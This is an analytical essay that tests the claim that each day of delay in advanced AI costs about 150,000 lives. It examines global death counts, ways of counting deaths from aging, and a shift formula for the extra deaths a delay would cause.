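# Estimating deaths from aging and disease during a delay in advanced AI

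## The claim that each day of delay costs 150,000 lives

People who oppose slowing down artificial intelligence sometimes argue that each day governments or companies delay it leads to 150,000 or more deaths. About 60 million people die worldwide each year, or more than 150,000 a day, and they argue that advanced AI would speed up medical research so much that doctors could prevent most of these deaths. "Advanced AI" here means AI that can do most scientific thinking at least as well as human experts. The term includes artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence, a system that far outperforms them.

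The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the fullest statement of the argument in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares futures with and without superintelligence. Without it, 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other causes. With it, people face new dangers from AI, up to the death of everyone, but gain a chance at cures for all diseases and therapies that restore youthful health to the old. Bostrom compares developing AI to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which critics of AI development have used. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. Surgery brings a much larger risk of dying during the operation but, if it succeeds, many more years in better health. A more skillful surgeon may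 become available later, but the patient may die first. Bostrom also replies to the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent critics of the race to build superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". The paper then models how long it is worth waiting for safer AI.

Others are blunter. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and described deaths that a suppressed AI could have prevented as "a form of murder". The passage gives no number, and it names car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war as causes of death, but not aging. Matthew Barnett (2026) writes in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* that a decade of delay would mean "nearly a billion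 people will die" of disease and age-related decline whom faster medical progress might have saved. At 170,000 a day, ten years of deaths from every cause come to about 620 million, so Barnett's figure requires either a much higher yearly toll than today's or generous rounding, and he doesn't show how he calculated it.

Some people who cite the daily toll still want AI to go slower. *The costs of caution*, an essay from the blog Planned Obsolescence, responds to a man on Twitter who objected to calls for a moratorium on behalf of terminally ill people who could not wait for it to end. Its author takes the objection seriously, noting that about 150,000 people die each day and that sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths. She has grandparents in their nineties and thinks faster AI might be their best shot at more than a few more years, but she still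 favors slowing down because the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe seems too high.

This reasoning predates the current debate about AI. Bostrom (2002), in *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant*, applied it to research on aging. If a cure arrives in 25 years rather than 24, the additional deaths exceed the population of Canada. That is about 70 deaths a minute, or roughly 100,000 a day, presumably lower than the current figures because the fable is only about aging. In the story, a dragon representing aging eats 100,000 people every evening. This early version already includes a delay for the sake of safety. After twelve years of work, the king has a missile ready a week ahead of schedule. Firing it at once would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back by some four years, so the king orders another week of checks.

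Deaths during a delay matter most to people who give priority to those alive today. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* explains that for anyone who gives equal weight to all future generations, shortened lives now are negligible compared with the loss of everyone who might ever live. Bostrom's working paper takes the first standpoint, which philosophers call person-affecting, and leaves the second for later work. Barnett reaches a similar position for a different reason. He thinks that nobody can predict the effects of AI policy over billions of years, and that short-term effects are therefore the only sensible basis for a decision.

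### A count and a causal statement

The slogan joins two statements that need quite different evidence. One is a count: about 150,000 people die each day. These are the baseline deaths, meaning all deaths in the world per day or year at present mortality rates. Demographers can check the count, and AI has no part in it. The other statement is causal: these people would not have died but for the delay. Extra deaths are the ones that happen on the path with the delay and that medicine would have postponed on the path without it. (Postponed, since no treatment abolishes death for good.)

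A causal statement like this depends on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different. In Bostrom's fable, after the dragon is killed, the king laments that his people could have killed it five or ten years earlier and saved millions of lives. He is comparing what happened with what he imagines would have happened. Every estimate of extra deaths requires the same kind of comparison, and nobody can observe both histories.

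If every AI company stopped work tonight, a man who died of a stroke tomorrow morning would have died anyway, because no laboratory would have found a cure and got it to him overnight. His death is one of tomorrow's baseline deaths, not an extra death caused by the stop. Any deaths the stop caused would come later, among people whom a treatment would otherwise have reached in time.

Bostrom's sentence about 170,000 deaths a day is, strictly read, only a count. It becomes a charge against delay when the reader adds that the other path would have removed those deaths. Andreessen's talk of murder needs the causal statement from the start. To get there from the count takes four premises:

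1. Advanced AI yields effective treatments for the things people die of.
2. The treatments lower death rates widely, across most causes of death and most of the world.
3. They arrive sooner if advanced AI arrives sooner.
4. Nothing else would have supplied them in time.

The full 150,000 deaths a day follows only if all four premises hold completely, so that medicine could postpone practically every death and each day of delay in AI would delay treatments by a full day. If the premises hold only in part, the number is smaller but could still be well above zero.

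People who expect AI to produce treatments usually point to the amount of research it could do. *The costs of caution* imagines hundreds of millions of AI researchers, each better than the best humans, in place of today's tens of thousands of top biomedical scientists. It argues that someone who had expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should then see a good chance of one within years. Barnett agrees about the promise but argues for general-purpose AI agents that can do many kinds of job. Replying to a reader who put more hope in specialized tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, he doubted that better medical AI alone could reverse aging or cure cancer. More money for medical research in 1925, he wrote, would not have filled hospitals with MRI scanners, because the scanners depended on other industries that did not yet exist, such as large-scale helium liquefaction.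 His example also raises a problem for the slogan, because if cures need new industries, they may come well after the AI does.

The treatments might not reach most people. One reader of *The costs of caution* asked why anyone should expect the owners of advanced AI to care for the poor and sick, when cures for many of the worst diseases already exist but do not reach those who cannot pay. If AI found every cure but access did not improve, death rates would fall in some countries and barely change in others.

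Another reader recalled that scientists designed the Covid vaccine quickly, but human trials, manufacture and distribution took far longer. Bostrom accepts a version of this point. He does not expect systems just short of AGI to cut mortality quickly, because many medical innovations need extensive trials and then more time to reach global scale. A third reader answered that even with years of trials, AI arriving in 2035 might bring a cure for cancer forward from 2200 to 2040. Slow trials do postpone the benefit, but it seems right that a delay in AI can still lead to more deaths if it makes the trials start later.

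The premise that nothing else would prevent these deaths draws the most direct opposition. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list other ways to save the sick and dying. Biomedical research, such as work on gene therapy and cancer vaccines, can continue without superintelligence, and narrow AI built for particular scientific tasks can help. Brain preservation might keep people in storage until later medicine can revive them, though this is much the most speculative option, since nobody has ever been revived that way. Yudkowsky and Soares also respond to the argument that "Delaying superintelligence literally costs lives" by saying that it would if superintelligence were not going to kill exactly the same people. This objection challenges an assumption behind all four premises, that people would survive if there were no delay.

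Barnett and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how much narrow AI can do. If specialized systems can find most of the treatments, governments could hold back general AI with little harm to patients. Barnett thinks this is wishful thinking, because the abilities that make general agents dangerous are the same ones that would make them so useful for research. Bostrom allows that an effective anti-aging therapy from another source could make the best date for launching AGI considerably later, and considers this more plausible if AGI is still several decades away.

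### What a delay is

"Delay" can refer to several policies, which may not harm patients equally. One is a pause, which temporarily stops work on more capable systems. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible to allow time for an international agreement on a long slowdown.

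A slower pace keeps the work going but spreads it over more years. Dario Amodei (2026) called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and he accepts most of the medical argument. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. His father's death supports both sides of the dispute. A cure a few years earlier would have saved him, which is central to the case against delay, but the cure came without advanced AI.

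A company can also finish a system and then hold it back. Bostrom treats the time until AGI is technically ready separately from any deliberate wait before deployment, partly because researchers could learn more about safety once they had the real system to study. As a small current example, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, commits Anthropic to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the promise absurdly small. The rule does not forbid anyone to use the new model on a disease, so it could harm patients only by delaying later, better models, and that delay might be shorter than 14 days. Applying the slogan's 150,000 deaths a day to the 14-day wait would nevertheless give 2.1 million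 deaths.

The length of a delay is how much later advanced AI arrives because of the policy. The delay can last longer than the policy. The LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that a pause would frighten off investors and probably turn into an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and progress. If so, a pause planned for one year might delay advanced AI by many years.

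### Mortality hazard and life expectancy

A treatment "lowers death rates" if it lowers the mortality hazard, the number of deaths per person per year among people of a given age or group. If 7 in every 10,000 healthy twenty-year-olds die within a year, their hazard is 0.0007. Life expectancy summarizes a set of hazards as the average number of years a person would have left if the hazards of a given period applied at every later age.

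If the hazard *m* is the same at all ages, the share of a group still alive after *t* years is e^(−*mt*), and the average remaining life is 1/*m* years. Bostrom uses this to describe life after a successful launch of superintelligence. Healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries die at a rate of about 0.05–0.08% a year. If medicine could hold everyone at that rate permanently, life expectancy would be about 1/0.0007, or some 1,400 years. The only bold assumption in this calculation is that the hazard would stop rising with age.

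In real populations, the hazard rises steeply through adult life, so the simple relation between hazard and life expectancy is misleading. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have about 40 years left on average, based on a world life expectancy at birth of roughly 73 and a median age a little over 30. His basic model represents this as a constant hazard of 1 in 40 per year. Among eight billion people, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number, because most people alive now are decades away from their riskiest years. Bostrom chose the constant hazard to match the average remaining lifespan, but it greatly overstates the number of deaths during a delay of a year or two.

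## Counting the world's daily deaths and their causes

The figure of about 60 million deaths a year is an estimate, because many governments do not register every death. Demographers combine existing records with surveys and statistical models. The most detailed estimate comes from the Global Burden of Disease Study (GBD), an international project led by the University of Washington. For the study's latest round, *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators, 2025) estimates that 60.0 million people died worldwide in 2023, or 164,500 a day. The researchers think the true number very probably lies between 59.0 and 61.2 million, their 95% uncertainty interval.

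Other estimates are slightly higher. In *World health statistics 2026* (2026), the World Health Organization (WHO) estimates 61 million deaths for the same year. The UN's 2024 revision of its population estimates puts the total at about 62 million, which matches Bostrom's 170,000 a day. The highest and lowest of these totals differ by about 3%, or 5,000 deaths a day.

### How demographers make the count

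Civil registration, in which an official records each death as it happens, is the best source. The GBD 2023 Demographics Collaborators (2025), in *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates*, calculate that governments registered 59.8% of the world's deaths in 2015–19. High-income countries registered 99.6% of theirs and sub-Saharan Africa 6.5%. (These percentages are themselves partly the product of a model, because nobody has an independent count of the unregistered deaths.)

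Surveys fill some of the gap. Interviewers ask women whether each child they have borne is still alive, and they ask adults the same about their brothers and sisters. The GBD team uses the answers about children to estimate death rates up to age 14 and the answers about siblings for ages 15 to 49. In 15 countries, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa, researchers also track births and deaths in particular communities, at 38 sites in all.

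Surveys are much less useful for estimating deaths among old people. The Demographics Collaborators left out sibling histories for people in their fifties because the data were sparse and gave death rates that were too low. Where registration is poor, estimates of deaths at 70 or 80, the ages that matter most to an argument about aging, therefore depend heavily on the model.

The model first predicts the death rate for each age, sex, place and year from factors associated with mortality, including income, schooling, fertility, HIV and Covid. It then compares these predictions with the data and adjusts them, assuming that neighboring ages and years resemble each other. The researchers add deaths from wars, disasters and other sudden events that follow no trend, and multiply the resulting rates by the population.

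A change of method can change the results substantially. For sub-Saharan Africa, the new model gave death rates that were on average 87% higher at ages 5–14 than in the previous round, and 13% lower from age 50 upward. The previous round had partly borrowed its age patterns from countries with better records, and the UN still uses a version of that approach. An uncertainty interval from a single model may not allow enough for errors of this kind.

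The width of the global interval depends mostly on China and India. The Demographics Collaborators estimate 10.7 million deaths in China (9.8 to 11.5 million) and 9.85 million in India (9.2 to 10.5 million), while the figure for the United States, 3.09 million, has no visible uncertainty. If the errors for China and India are independent, those two countries alone would produce an interval about as wide as the published global one, so the published interval is, if anything, a little narrow. Still, an error of one or two million deaths a year changes the daily toll by only 3,000 to 5,500, which is small compared with the uncertainty about what AI could do for medicine.

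A count based on 2023 may also be higher than in a normal year. WHO estimates that 3.3 million more people died in 2023 than expected from earlier trends, while the pandemic and its disruptions were fading. Without those extra deaths, WHO's total would be 57.7 million, or 158,000 a day.

### When 150,000 a day was right

A toll of 150,000 deaths a day comes to 54.8 million a year. That figure is too high for 2000, when 50.7 million people died, or about 139,000 a day, according to the GBD, and it is too low now. It fits the years just before the pandemic. The largest five-year total in the GBD's current series, presumably for 2015–19, is 274.1 million deaths, an average of 54.8 million a year.

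WHO's older figures are also close to this. Friedman (2015), in *Which two things cause a quarter of all deaths in the world?*, reported WHO's estimate of 56 million deaths in 2012, or 153,000 a day. AARP's *Top 10 Causes of Death Worldwide* gives WHO's later estimate of 55.4 million for 2019, or 152,000 a day. The 2012 estimate is higher, although deaths were probably rising over the period. The two estimates come from different rounds, and revisions between rounds can be as large as several years of real change. Comparisons between years should therefore use estimates from the same round.

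Deaths are rising because there are more people and more of them are old. Yearly deaths grew by 35% between 1950 and 2023, even though the death rate, adjusted for age, fell by two-thirds. Since 2000, the GBD's total has risen by about 400,000 a year. If that continued, there would be about 61.3 million deaths in 2026, or 168,000 a day, so Bostrom's figure is a good approximation for the present.

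### What people die of, and at what age

The cause of a death is harder to establish than the death itself. Of the 61 million deaths in 2023, countries reported about 21 million to WHO with a cause, and only about 12 million with a cause specific enough to be useful. Nearly a third of countries have never reported causes of death, according to WHO's *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026).

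Researchers partly make up for this with verbal autopsies, in which relatives describe the dead person's last illness to an interviewer. Existing death certificates also need correcting, because doctors often write down something vague or an intermediate step such as heart failure. The GBD team reassigns these deaths to the underlying causes it considers most likely. If more than half of the deaths a source records in a given year have serious problems of this kind, the team leaves that source out. Models then supply estimates for the places and years with little or no data.

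Cause-of-death statistics assign each death exactly one cause. Our World in Data's *Causes of Death* warns that this is a simplification, because people often die with several diseases that all contribute. If an 85-year-old with diabetes and a weak heart dies after catching pneumonia, the death could reasonably be counted under any of the three conditions.

The GBD divides all causes of death into three broad groups. The injury figures here are the total minus the other two groups.

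| Group | Deaths in 2023 | Share | Change since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-communicable diseases | 44.8 million | 75% | +44% |
| Infections, maternal, neonatal and nutritional causes | 10.3 million | 17% | −31% |
| Injuries | 4.9 million | 8% | +7% |

Diseases of the heart and blood vessels killed 19.2 million people in 2023, according to Scimex's *Heart-related diseases caused 1-in-3 deaths globally in 2023*, a summary of GBD results. Cancers killed another 10.6 million. Together, they accounted for half of all deaths. Among infectious, maternal, neonatal and nutritional causes, the largest were respiratory infections and tuberculosis, with 4.3 million deaths, and disorders of newborns, with 1.6 million.

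WHO's breakdown is similar. Anderson (2026), in *COVID-19 Drops Out Of World's Top 10 Causes Of Death*, reports that ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the heart, killed about 9.5 million people in 2023. Stroke killed 6.8 million, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease 3.6 million, and Alzheimer's disease and other dementias 2.1 million. The two sources' estimates can differ more for single diseases than for the total. WHO estimates 1.8 million deaths from lung cancer, while the GBD estimates 2.0 million, with an uncertainty interval that starts just above WHO's number.

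No single cure would prevent most deaths. WHO's *The top 10 causes of death* (2026) attributes 33 million deaths to the ten leading causes combined. If medicine eliminated all ten, 28 million people a year would still die of other causes, not counting survivors who would soon die of something else.

Most deaths now come late in life, though less uniformly than the argument about aging might suggest. Worldwide, the mean age at death rose from 46.8 years in 1990 to 63.4 in 2023, and more people die at 80–84 than in any other five-year age band. But 4.67 million of those who died in 2023 were children under five. In high-income countries, the mean age at death was 80.9 for women and 74.8 for men. In sub-Saharan Africa, it was 38.0 for women and 35.6 for men. Those low averages partly reflect how young the region's population is, but they also mean that a therapy for aging alone would postpone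 a much smaller share of deaths there. (The difference is greater still in years of life lost, which give more weight to deaths at young ages.)

### Three ways to count deaths from aging

Aging is not one of the GBD's 292 causes of death, but it makes people more likely to die of heart disease, cancer or pneumonia. The number of deaths "from aging" therefore depends on which deaths are attributed to it, and people in the debate have done this in at least three ways.

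Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist who campaigns for research on reversing aging, estimated that aging causes about two-thirds of all deaths, or 100,000 a day when the total was 150,000. Two-thirds of the deaths in 2023 would be 40 million, or 110,000 a day. The two-thirds figure is a rule of thumb, and it has the advantage of leaving out most deaths of children and young adults.

Chang and colleagues (2019) took a more systematic approach in *Measuring population ageing*, using data from an earlier GBD round. They classed a disease as age-related if its incidence among adults rose increasingly steeply with age. The 92 diseases that met this criterion made up about half of the disease burden among adults. Burden includes years of disability as well as early death, so this share can't be converted directly into a number of daily deaths.

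The total for non-communicable diseases, 44.8 million deaths a year or 123,000 a day, is a rough substitute for the number of deaths from aging. It includes birth defects, which are unrelated to aging, and leaves out pneumonia and falls, which kill many frail people.

One can also ignore causes and ask how many people would die if everyone had the mortality hazard of a healthy young adult. Any deaths above that number count as the result of aging or of some other removable disadvantage. Bostrom's range for that hazard was 0.05–0.08% a year. At 0.07%, a world of 8.1 billion people would have

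0.0007 × 8.1 billion = 5.7 million deaths a year.

Subtracting these from the actual 60.0 million leaves about 54 million, or 149,000 a day. Under this definition, these 54 million are the avertable deaths, meaning the baseline deaths that the treatments would postpone once everyone had them. The choice of hazard makes little difference, because young adults die so rarely that the deduction is small either way. A hazard of 0.05% gives 153,000 a day, and 0.08% gives 147,000.

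The result almost exactly matches the slogan, but only by coincidence. The slogan's 150,000 was the number of people who died each day worldwide, from all causes, in the late 2010s. The yearly total has since grown by about 5 million, and deducting 5.7 million roughly cancels that growth. The young-adult calculation is a better argument for "150,000 lives a day" than the slogan's original one, but it is also much more demanding.

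The figure of 54 million deaths a year rests on the demanding assumption that every kind of death falls to the level of healthy young people in rich countries. It includes a baby who dies of malaria and a 45-year-old killed by a truck on a road without a sidewalk. A drug that reversed aging would save neither of them. Excluding children under five lowers the figure to about 50 million a year, or 137,000 a day.

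If the treatments had no effect on infections, injuries, childbirth or malnutrition, they could postpone at most the 44.8 million deaths from non-communicable diseases. This limit is probably too low for a therapy that restored youthful health, since an 80-year-old with the body of a 25-year-old would survive many of the infections and falls that now kill people at 80.

| Definition, applied to 2023 | Deaths a year | Deaths a day |
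|---|---|---|
| De Grey's two-thirds | 40 million | 110,000 |
| Non-communicable diseases | 44.8 million | 123,000 |
| Above the young-adult hazard, without under-fives | about 50 million | 137,000 |
| Above the young-adult hazard | about 54 million | 149,000 |
| All deaths | 60.0 million | 164,500 |

For a claim about therapies against aging, 110,000 to 137,000 deaths a day seems the most defensible starting point. The full 149,000 suits only the broader claim that advanced AI would also end deaths from infection, accidents and poverty. All of these figures are upper limits that would apply only if treatments worked completely and reached everyone.

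### Deaths that existing tools could prevent

Some of these deaths could be prevented without new science, and tuberculosis is the clearest example. The Causes of Death Collaborators estimate that 908,000 people died in 2023 of strains that a standard course of antibiotics usually cures, not counting those who also had HIV. That is about 2,500 deaths a day.

Deaths of young children are a larger category. Worldwide, about 36 of every 1,000 children die before the age of five. In central Europe, which in the GBD's scheme includes Albania and Romania as well as Czechia, fewer than 5 do. If every country had central Europe's rate, under-five deaths would fall from 4.67 million a year to about 620,000, saving about 11,000 children a day. Clean water, food and higher incomes explain much of the difference, so medicine alone would not close it, but everything needed to close it already exists in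 central Europe.

In principle, preventing heart disease and stroke could avert the most deaths. The GBD attributes 79.6% of the burden of cardiovascular disease to risks that people or governments can change, such as excess weight and high blood sugar. If the same share of cardiovascular deaths were due to these risks, that would be about 15 million deaths a year, or 42,000 a day.

That number is an upper limit. Attributing deaths to a risk factor means comparing the world as it is with one in which everyone has the ideal weight, blood sugar and so on, and no country comes near that. Many of these people are also old, and would gain a few years rather than decades. WHO similarly estimates that air pollution contributed to 6.6 million deaths in 2021, but many of those deaths were from heart disease and stroke, so the two figures can't simply be added.

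Deaths from tuberculosis, deaths in childhood and deaths from cardiovascular risks total roughly 20 million a year, a third of all deaths. About 5 million of these could be prevented by measures that plainly work but have not reached the people who need them. Preventing the other 15 million would require large changes in how people live, or many more people taking preventive drugs for decades. The Causes of Death Collaborators cite *Global Health 2050*, a report by a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet*, which similarly concluded that well-targeted spending could cut the chance of dying before 70 by as much as half by the middle of the century.

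Governments could prevent these deaths during a delay without advanced AI, and any deaths they prevented would not count toward the delay's toll. Past experience gives limited reason to expect that they will. Tuberculosis has been curable with drugs since the mid-twentieth century, but it still kills about a million people a year.

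## Working out which deaths a delay causes

To find how many deaths a delay in AI causes, one has to compare two paths. On the first, AI research continues as planned. On the second, some policy makes advanced AI arrive *d* years later, and whatever doesn't depend on AI stays the same. The extra deaths are the deaths on the second path minus the deaths on the first, over the years in which treatments for aging and disease spread. Even if those treatments could postpone 54 million deaths a year, a delay won't always cause 54 million extra deaths a year.

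*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) values research in the same way. It compares a world where science goes on as usual with one where all science stops for a year, and takes the difference in total well-being as the value of a year of science. The basic model assumes that the pause does not change the chance of human extinction. An estimate of extra deaths likewise leaves out any deaths that AI itself might cause, which have to be weighed separately.

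### The shift calculation

Suppose that D₀ people die each year before the treatments exist, and D₁ once everyone has them. In between, annual deaths fall along a curve that could be steep or gradual, perhaps with a flat stretch while factories catch up with demand. Suppose also that the population is constant and that the delay moves the whole curve *d* years later without changing its shape.

Now count the deaths on both paths from today until some date long after the treatments have spread. The path with the delay has *d* additional years at the old level, D₀, before deaths begin to fall. The path without the delay finishes its decline earlier, so it has *d* additional years at the new level, D₁. Everything else appears in both totals and cancels out:

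extra deaths = *d* × D₀ − *d* × D₁ = *d* × (D₀ − D₁).

The number of deaths a delay causes does not depend on the shape of the decline. The philosopher Toby Ord derives the same result for the value of humanity's future in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. Bringing all progress forward by a short time adds roughly the final level of value minus the present level, multiplied by the length of the shift, regardless of how value rises and falls in between. A delay subtracts the same amount. Ord's result is approximate because value may be changing at either end of the curve. For deaths, the result is exact if the yearly number is steady before the treatments arrive and after they have spread.

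Two examples confirm this. In both, treatments cut deaths from 60 million to 6 million a year. If everyone received the treatments on the same day, a one-year delay would mean one more year with 60 million deaths instead of 6 million, or 54 million extra deaths.

Suppose instead that annual deaths fell steadily over ten years, by 5.4 million each year. With a one-year delay, the gap between the delayed and undelayed paths would open gradually during the first year, adding 2.7 million deaths. For the next nine years, the delayed path would have 5.4 million more deaths a year, or 48.6 million in all. The gap would close during the eleventh year, adding another 2.7 million. The total is again 54 million.

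### When the extra deaths happen

In both examples, the delay causes no deaths until the date when the treatments would otherwise have begun to reach patients. Suppose a government stops AI research for all of 2027, and the treatments would otherwise have started to lower death rates in 2041. The extra deaths then happen from 2041 onward, and anyone who dies in 2027 would have died with or without the delay.

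Clancy builds a similar lag into his model. A pause in science doesn't affect anyone's income or health for the first *T* years, because discoveries take time to become technologies and more time to spread around the world. In his introductory example, a parent can slow science by a year, and only the grandchild would have gained from that year's research.

Extra deaths can happen during the delay itself if the delay lasts longer than the wait for treatments, or if treatments follow AI almost at once. Bostrom assumes the latter in his simpler models, where the death rate drops the moment superintelligence launches. If a company had such a system ready and held it back, each day of waiting would cause the deaths the system could have prevented that day. The slogan about 150,000 lives a day fits this situation much better than it fits a pause in research today.

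Slow trials don't reduce the number of extra deaths caused by a delay in AI. If trials take five years longer, deaths start to fall five years later on both paths, and a one-year delay still leads to 54 million extra deaths. If the rollout takes thirty years instead of ten, the gap between the paths shrinks to 1.8 million deaths a year but lasts about three times as long, so the total is about the same.

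A slow rollout causes a great many deaths, but they occur whether or not AI is delayed. Stretching an even rollout from ten years to thirty would lead to 540 million more deaths, ten times as many as a one-year delay in AI would cause.

Even more people will die before any treatment arrives. If the treatments are 15 years away, 900 million people will die first at the present rate, or about 970 million if yearly deaths keep growing as they have since 2000. Faster growth could bring the number above a billion. All of these people die with or without the delay, and only an earlier arrival date could save any of them. A one-year delay adds about a twentieth to their number.

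### Deaths are postponed, not abolished

Air pollution researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. COMEAP's *The Mortality Effects of Long-Term Exposure to Particulate Air Pollution* (2010), a report by a British government advisory committee, points out that cleaner air postpones deaths rather than preventing them, because everyone dies eventually. When death rates fall, fewer people die in the first years. The population then becomes larger and older than it would have been, and the yearly number of deaths rises again. The total number of deaths among the people alive at the start stays the same.

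In a population with 60 million births and 60 million deaths a year, a treatment that lengthens life will lower the number of deaths for a while, but if births stay the same, deaths must eventually return to 60 million a year. In the long run, D₁ therefore equals D₀ and the shift formula gives zero extra deaths. The formula is useful only for a period long enough for the treatments to spread but short compared with the years of life they add.

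Whether such a period exists depends on how good the treatments are. Suppose a delay makes 54 million people miss a treatment that would have given them the mortality hazard of a healthy young adult, 0.07% a year. With the treatment, fewer than 1% of them would have died in the next ten years. If the treatment would only have lowered their hazard to 20% a year, which gives an average of five more years, about 86% would have died within ten years anyway. The delay makes the same number of people die sooner in both cases, but they lose far more life in the first.

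One might count either of two groups here, which epidemiologists call etiologic cases and excess cases. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) explains this distinction, made by Sander Greenland and James Robins. An etiologic case is a person who would not have fallen ill when they did without the exposure under study. An excess case is a person who, without the exposure, would not have fallen ill by the end of the study. For AI, the exposure is the delay and the illness is death. Suppose a man of 90 dies in 2041 for lack of a drug that would have kept him alive until 2044. He is an etiologic case whenever the study ends, but he is an excess case only if it ends before he would have died in 2044. The shift formula counts excess cases. If the treatments add decades of life, the two counts are nearly the same, but for drugs that add a few months,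 the formula can miss most of the people affected.

Nobody could identify which deaths were the extra ones, even afterwards. COMEAP estimated that particles from human activity had an effect equivalent to nearly 29,000 deaths in the UK in 2008, with a loss of 340,000 years of life. If pollution was the sole cause of those deaths, each person lost an average of 11½ years. If it hastened every death that year, the average loss was six months. COMEAP considered both extremes very unlikely. It suggested that pollution contributed to as many as 200,000 deaths and shortened each of those lives by about two years, but called this speculative.

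Héroux, Anderson and colleagues (2017) defended similar estimates of deaths from air pollution in Europe against critics. They wrote that such numbers never referred to identifiable people, and preferred to calculate years of life lost. A treatment for aging would change nearly everyone's risk of death, as air pollution does, so the same caution applies to estimates of deaths from delaying it.

Counting deaths one disease at a time also misleads, because people who avoid dying of one disease eventually die of something else. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* describes a hypothetical group of workers followed until all of them have died. If an exposure increases the number who die of cancer, it must reduce the number who die of other causes by exactly as much, so it appears to protect against those causes. In the same way, a cure for cancer would eventually increase deaths from heart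 disease and dementia. An estimate should therefore compare deaths from all causes with and without the delay, rather than add up the deaths that separate cures would prevent.

### An older population, and people not yet born

The shift formula assumed that the number of deaths would stay constant without the treatments, but that number will probably rise. *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050* forecasts 50.8% more deaths in 2050 than in 2022, with an uncertainty interval of 40.2% to 64.6%. In this forecast, the age-adjusted death rate falls by about a quarter, but the share of people over 70 nearly doubles, from 6.4% to 12.2%, so total deaths still rise.

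According to *Population ageing and mortality during 1990–2017*, population aging added 12 million deaths in 2017 relative to 1990, but falling death rates limited the total increase to 9 million.

A delay in AI postpones the treatments but does not stop populations from aging in the meantime. The formula therefore needs the avertable deaths around the arrival date, not today's. If deaths grew at the forecast's average pace, there would be about 76 million a year by 2041. With some 6 million of those unavoidable, a one-year delay would lead to about 70 million extra deaths, not 54 million. A slow rollout would make the total slightly larger still, since more of the extra deaths would happen in later years, when the baseline is higher. (The growth forecast is much faster than the trend since 2000, so 70 million may be too high.)

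Some of these deaths don't count for people who care only about those alive today, as Bostrom does in his paper. If the treatments arrive in 25 years, everyone under 25 at that point will have been born after today. *Global, regional, and national levels and trends*, a study of deaths between the ages of 5 and 24, projects almost 12.9 million from 2025 through 2030 if death rates stay as they were in 2024, or a little over 2 million a year. Together with the 4.7 million children who die each year before age five, they make up about 11% of all deaths. The share will probably be smaller in 25 years, because more of the other deaths will be among the old. Anyone who gives future people equal weight should include these deaths.

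### Other routes to the same treatments

A delay in AI can postpone treatments only until the next-fastest route would have produced them. Suppose AI would bring the treatments in 2041 and ordinary research would bring the same ones in 2051. A one-year delay in AI postpones them by a year, but a thirty-year delay postpones them by only ten, because ordinary research produces them in 2051 anyway. With 54 million avertable deaths a year, the thirty-year delay causes 540 million extra deaths, not the 1.6 billion we would get by multiplying by all thirty years. If ordinary research would produce the treatments in 2038, before AI, a delay in AI would cause no extra deaths.

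The philosopher David Lewis, whom Gatto and Campbell quote, called two events redundant causes if either one alone would have produced the effect and it would not have happened without either. AI and ordinary research could be redundant causes of a cure. Ord applies the idea to the history of farming, which began independently in at least five parts of the world, so its first inventors probably brought forward something that would have happened anyway. In such cases, the benefit of the first invention lasts only until the next one would have arrived.

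Therapies developed without AGI may also supply part of the benefit. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, even without AGI, age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for AGI would then carry a lower risk of death than waiting ten years at current rates, because five years at full risk plus 45 years at a tenth of it is equivalent to roughly 9.5 years at full risk. In the shift formula, such a therapy lowers D₀, the number of deaths still happening when the AI treatments arrive.

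Ordinary research might produce some treatments sooner and others much later, or never, so the cap on how long a delay in advanced AI can postpone a treatment differs from one treatment to another. A delay might not postpone a cancer vaccine that is already in trials, but it might postpone a therapy by the full length of the delay if only advanced AI could design it.

### Pass-through and the full formula

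So far, the assumption has been that each year's delay in AI delays treatments by a year. In practice, treatments could be delayed by less. Pass-through is the share of a delay in AI that becomes a delay in treatments. If AI comes twelve months late and treatments come eight months late as a result, the pass-through is two-thirds.

The pass-through could be below 1 because medicine depends on other things that continue during the delay. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* notes that if only some kinds of progress moved ahead, the others would probably hold them back. The reverse should apply to a delay. While AI research stops, hospitals can still collect patient data, companies can build factories, and scientists can learn how to measure aging. If AI would have had to wait for any of these, it can make up some of the lost time when it arrives. But if AI is the only thing holding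 medicine back, the pass-through will be close to 1. It could even exceed 1 if, for example, a badly drafted moratorium also stopped the use of existing AI tools in biology.

The expected number of extra deaths is then:

**extra deaths = length of AI delay × pass-through × probability that AI brings the treatments first × avertable deaths**

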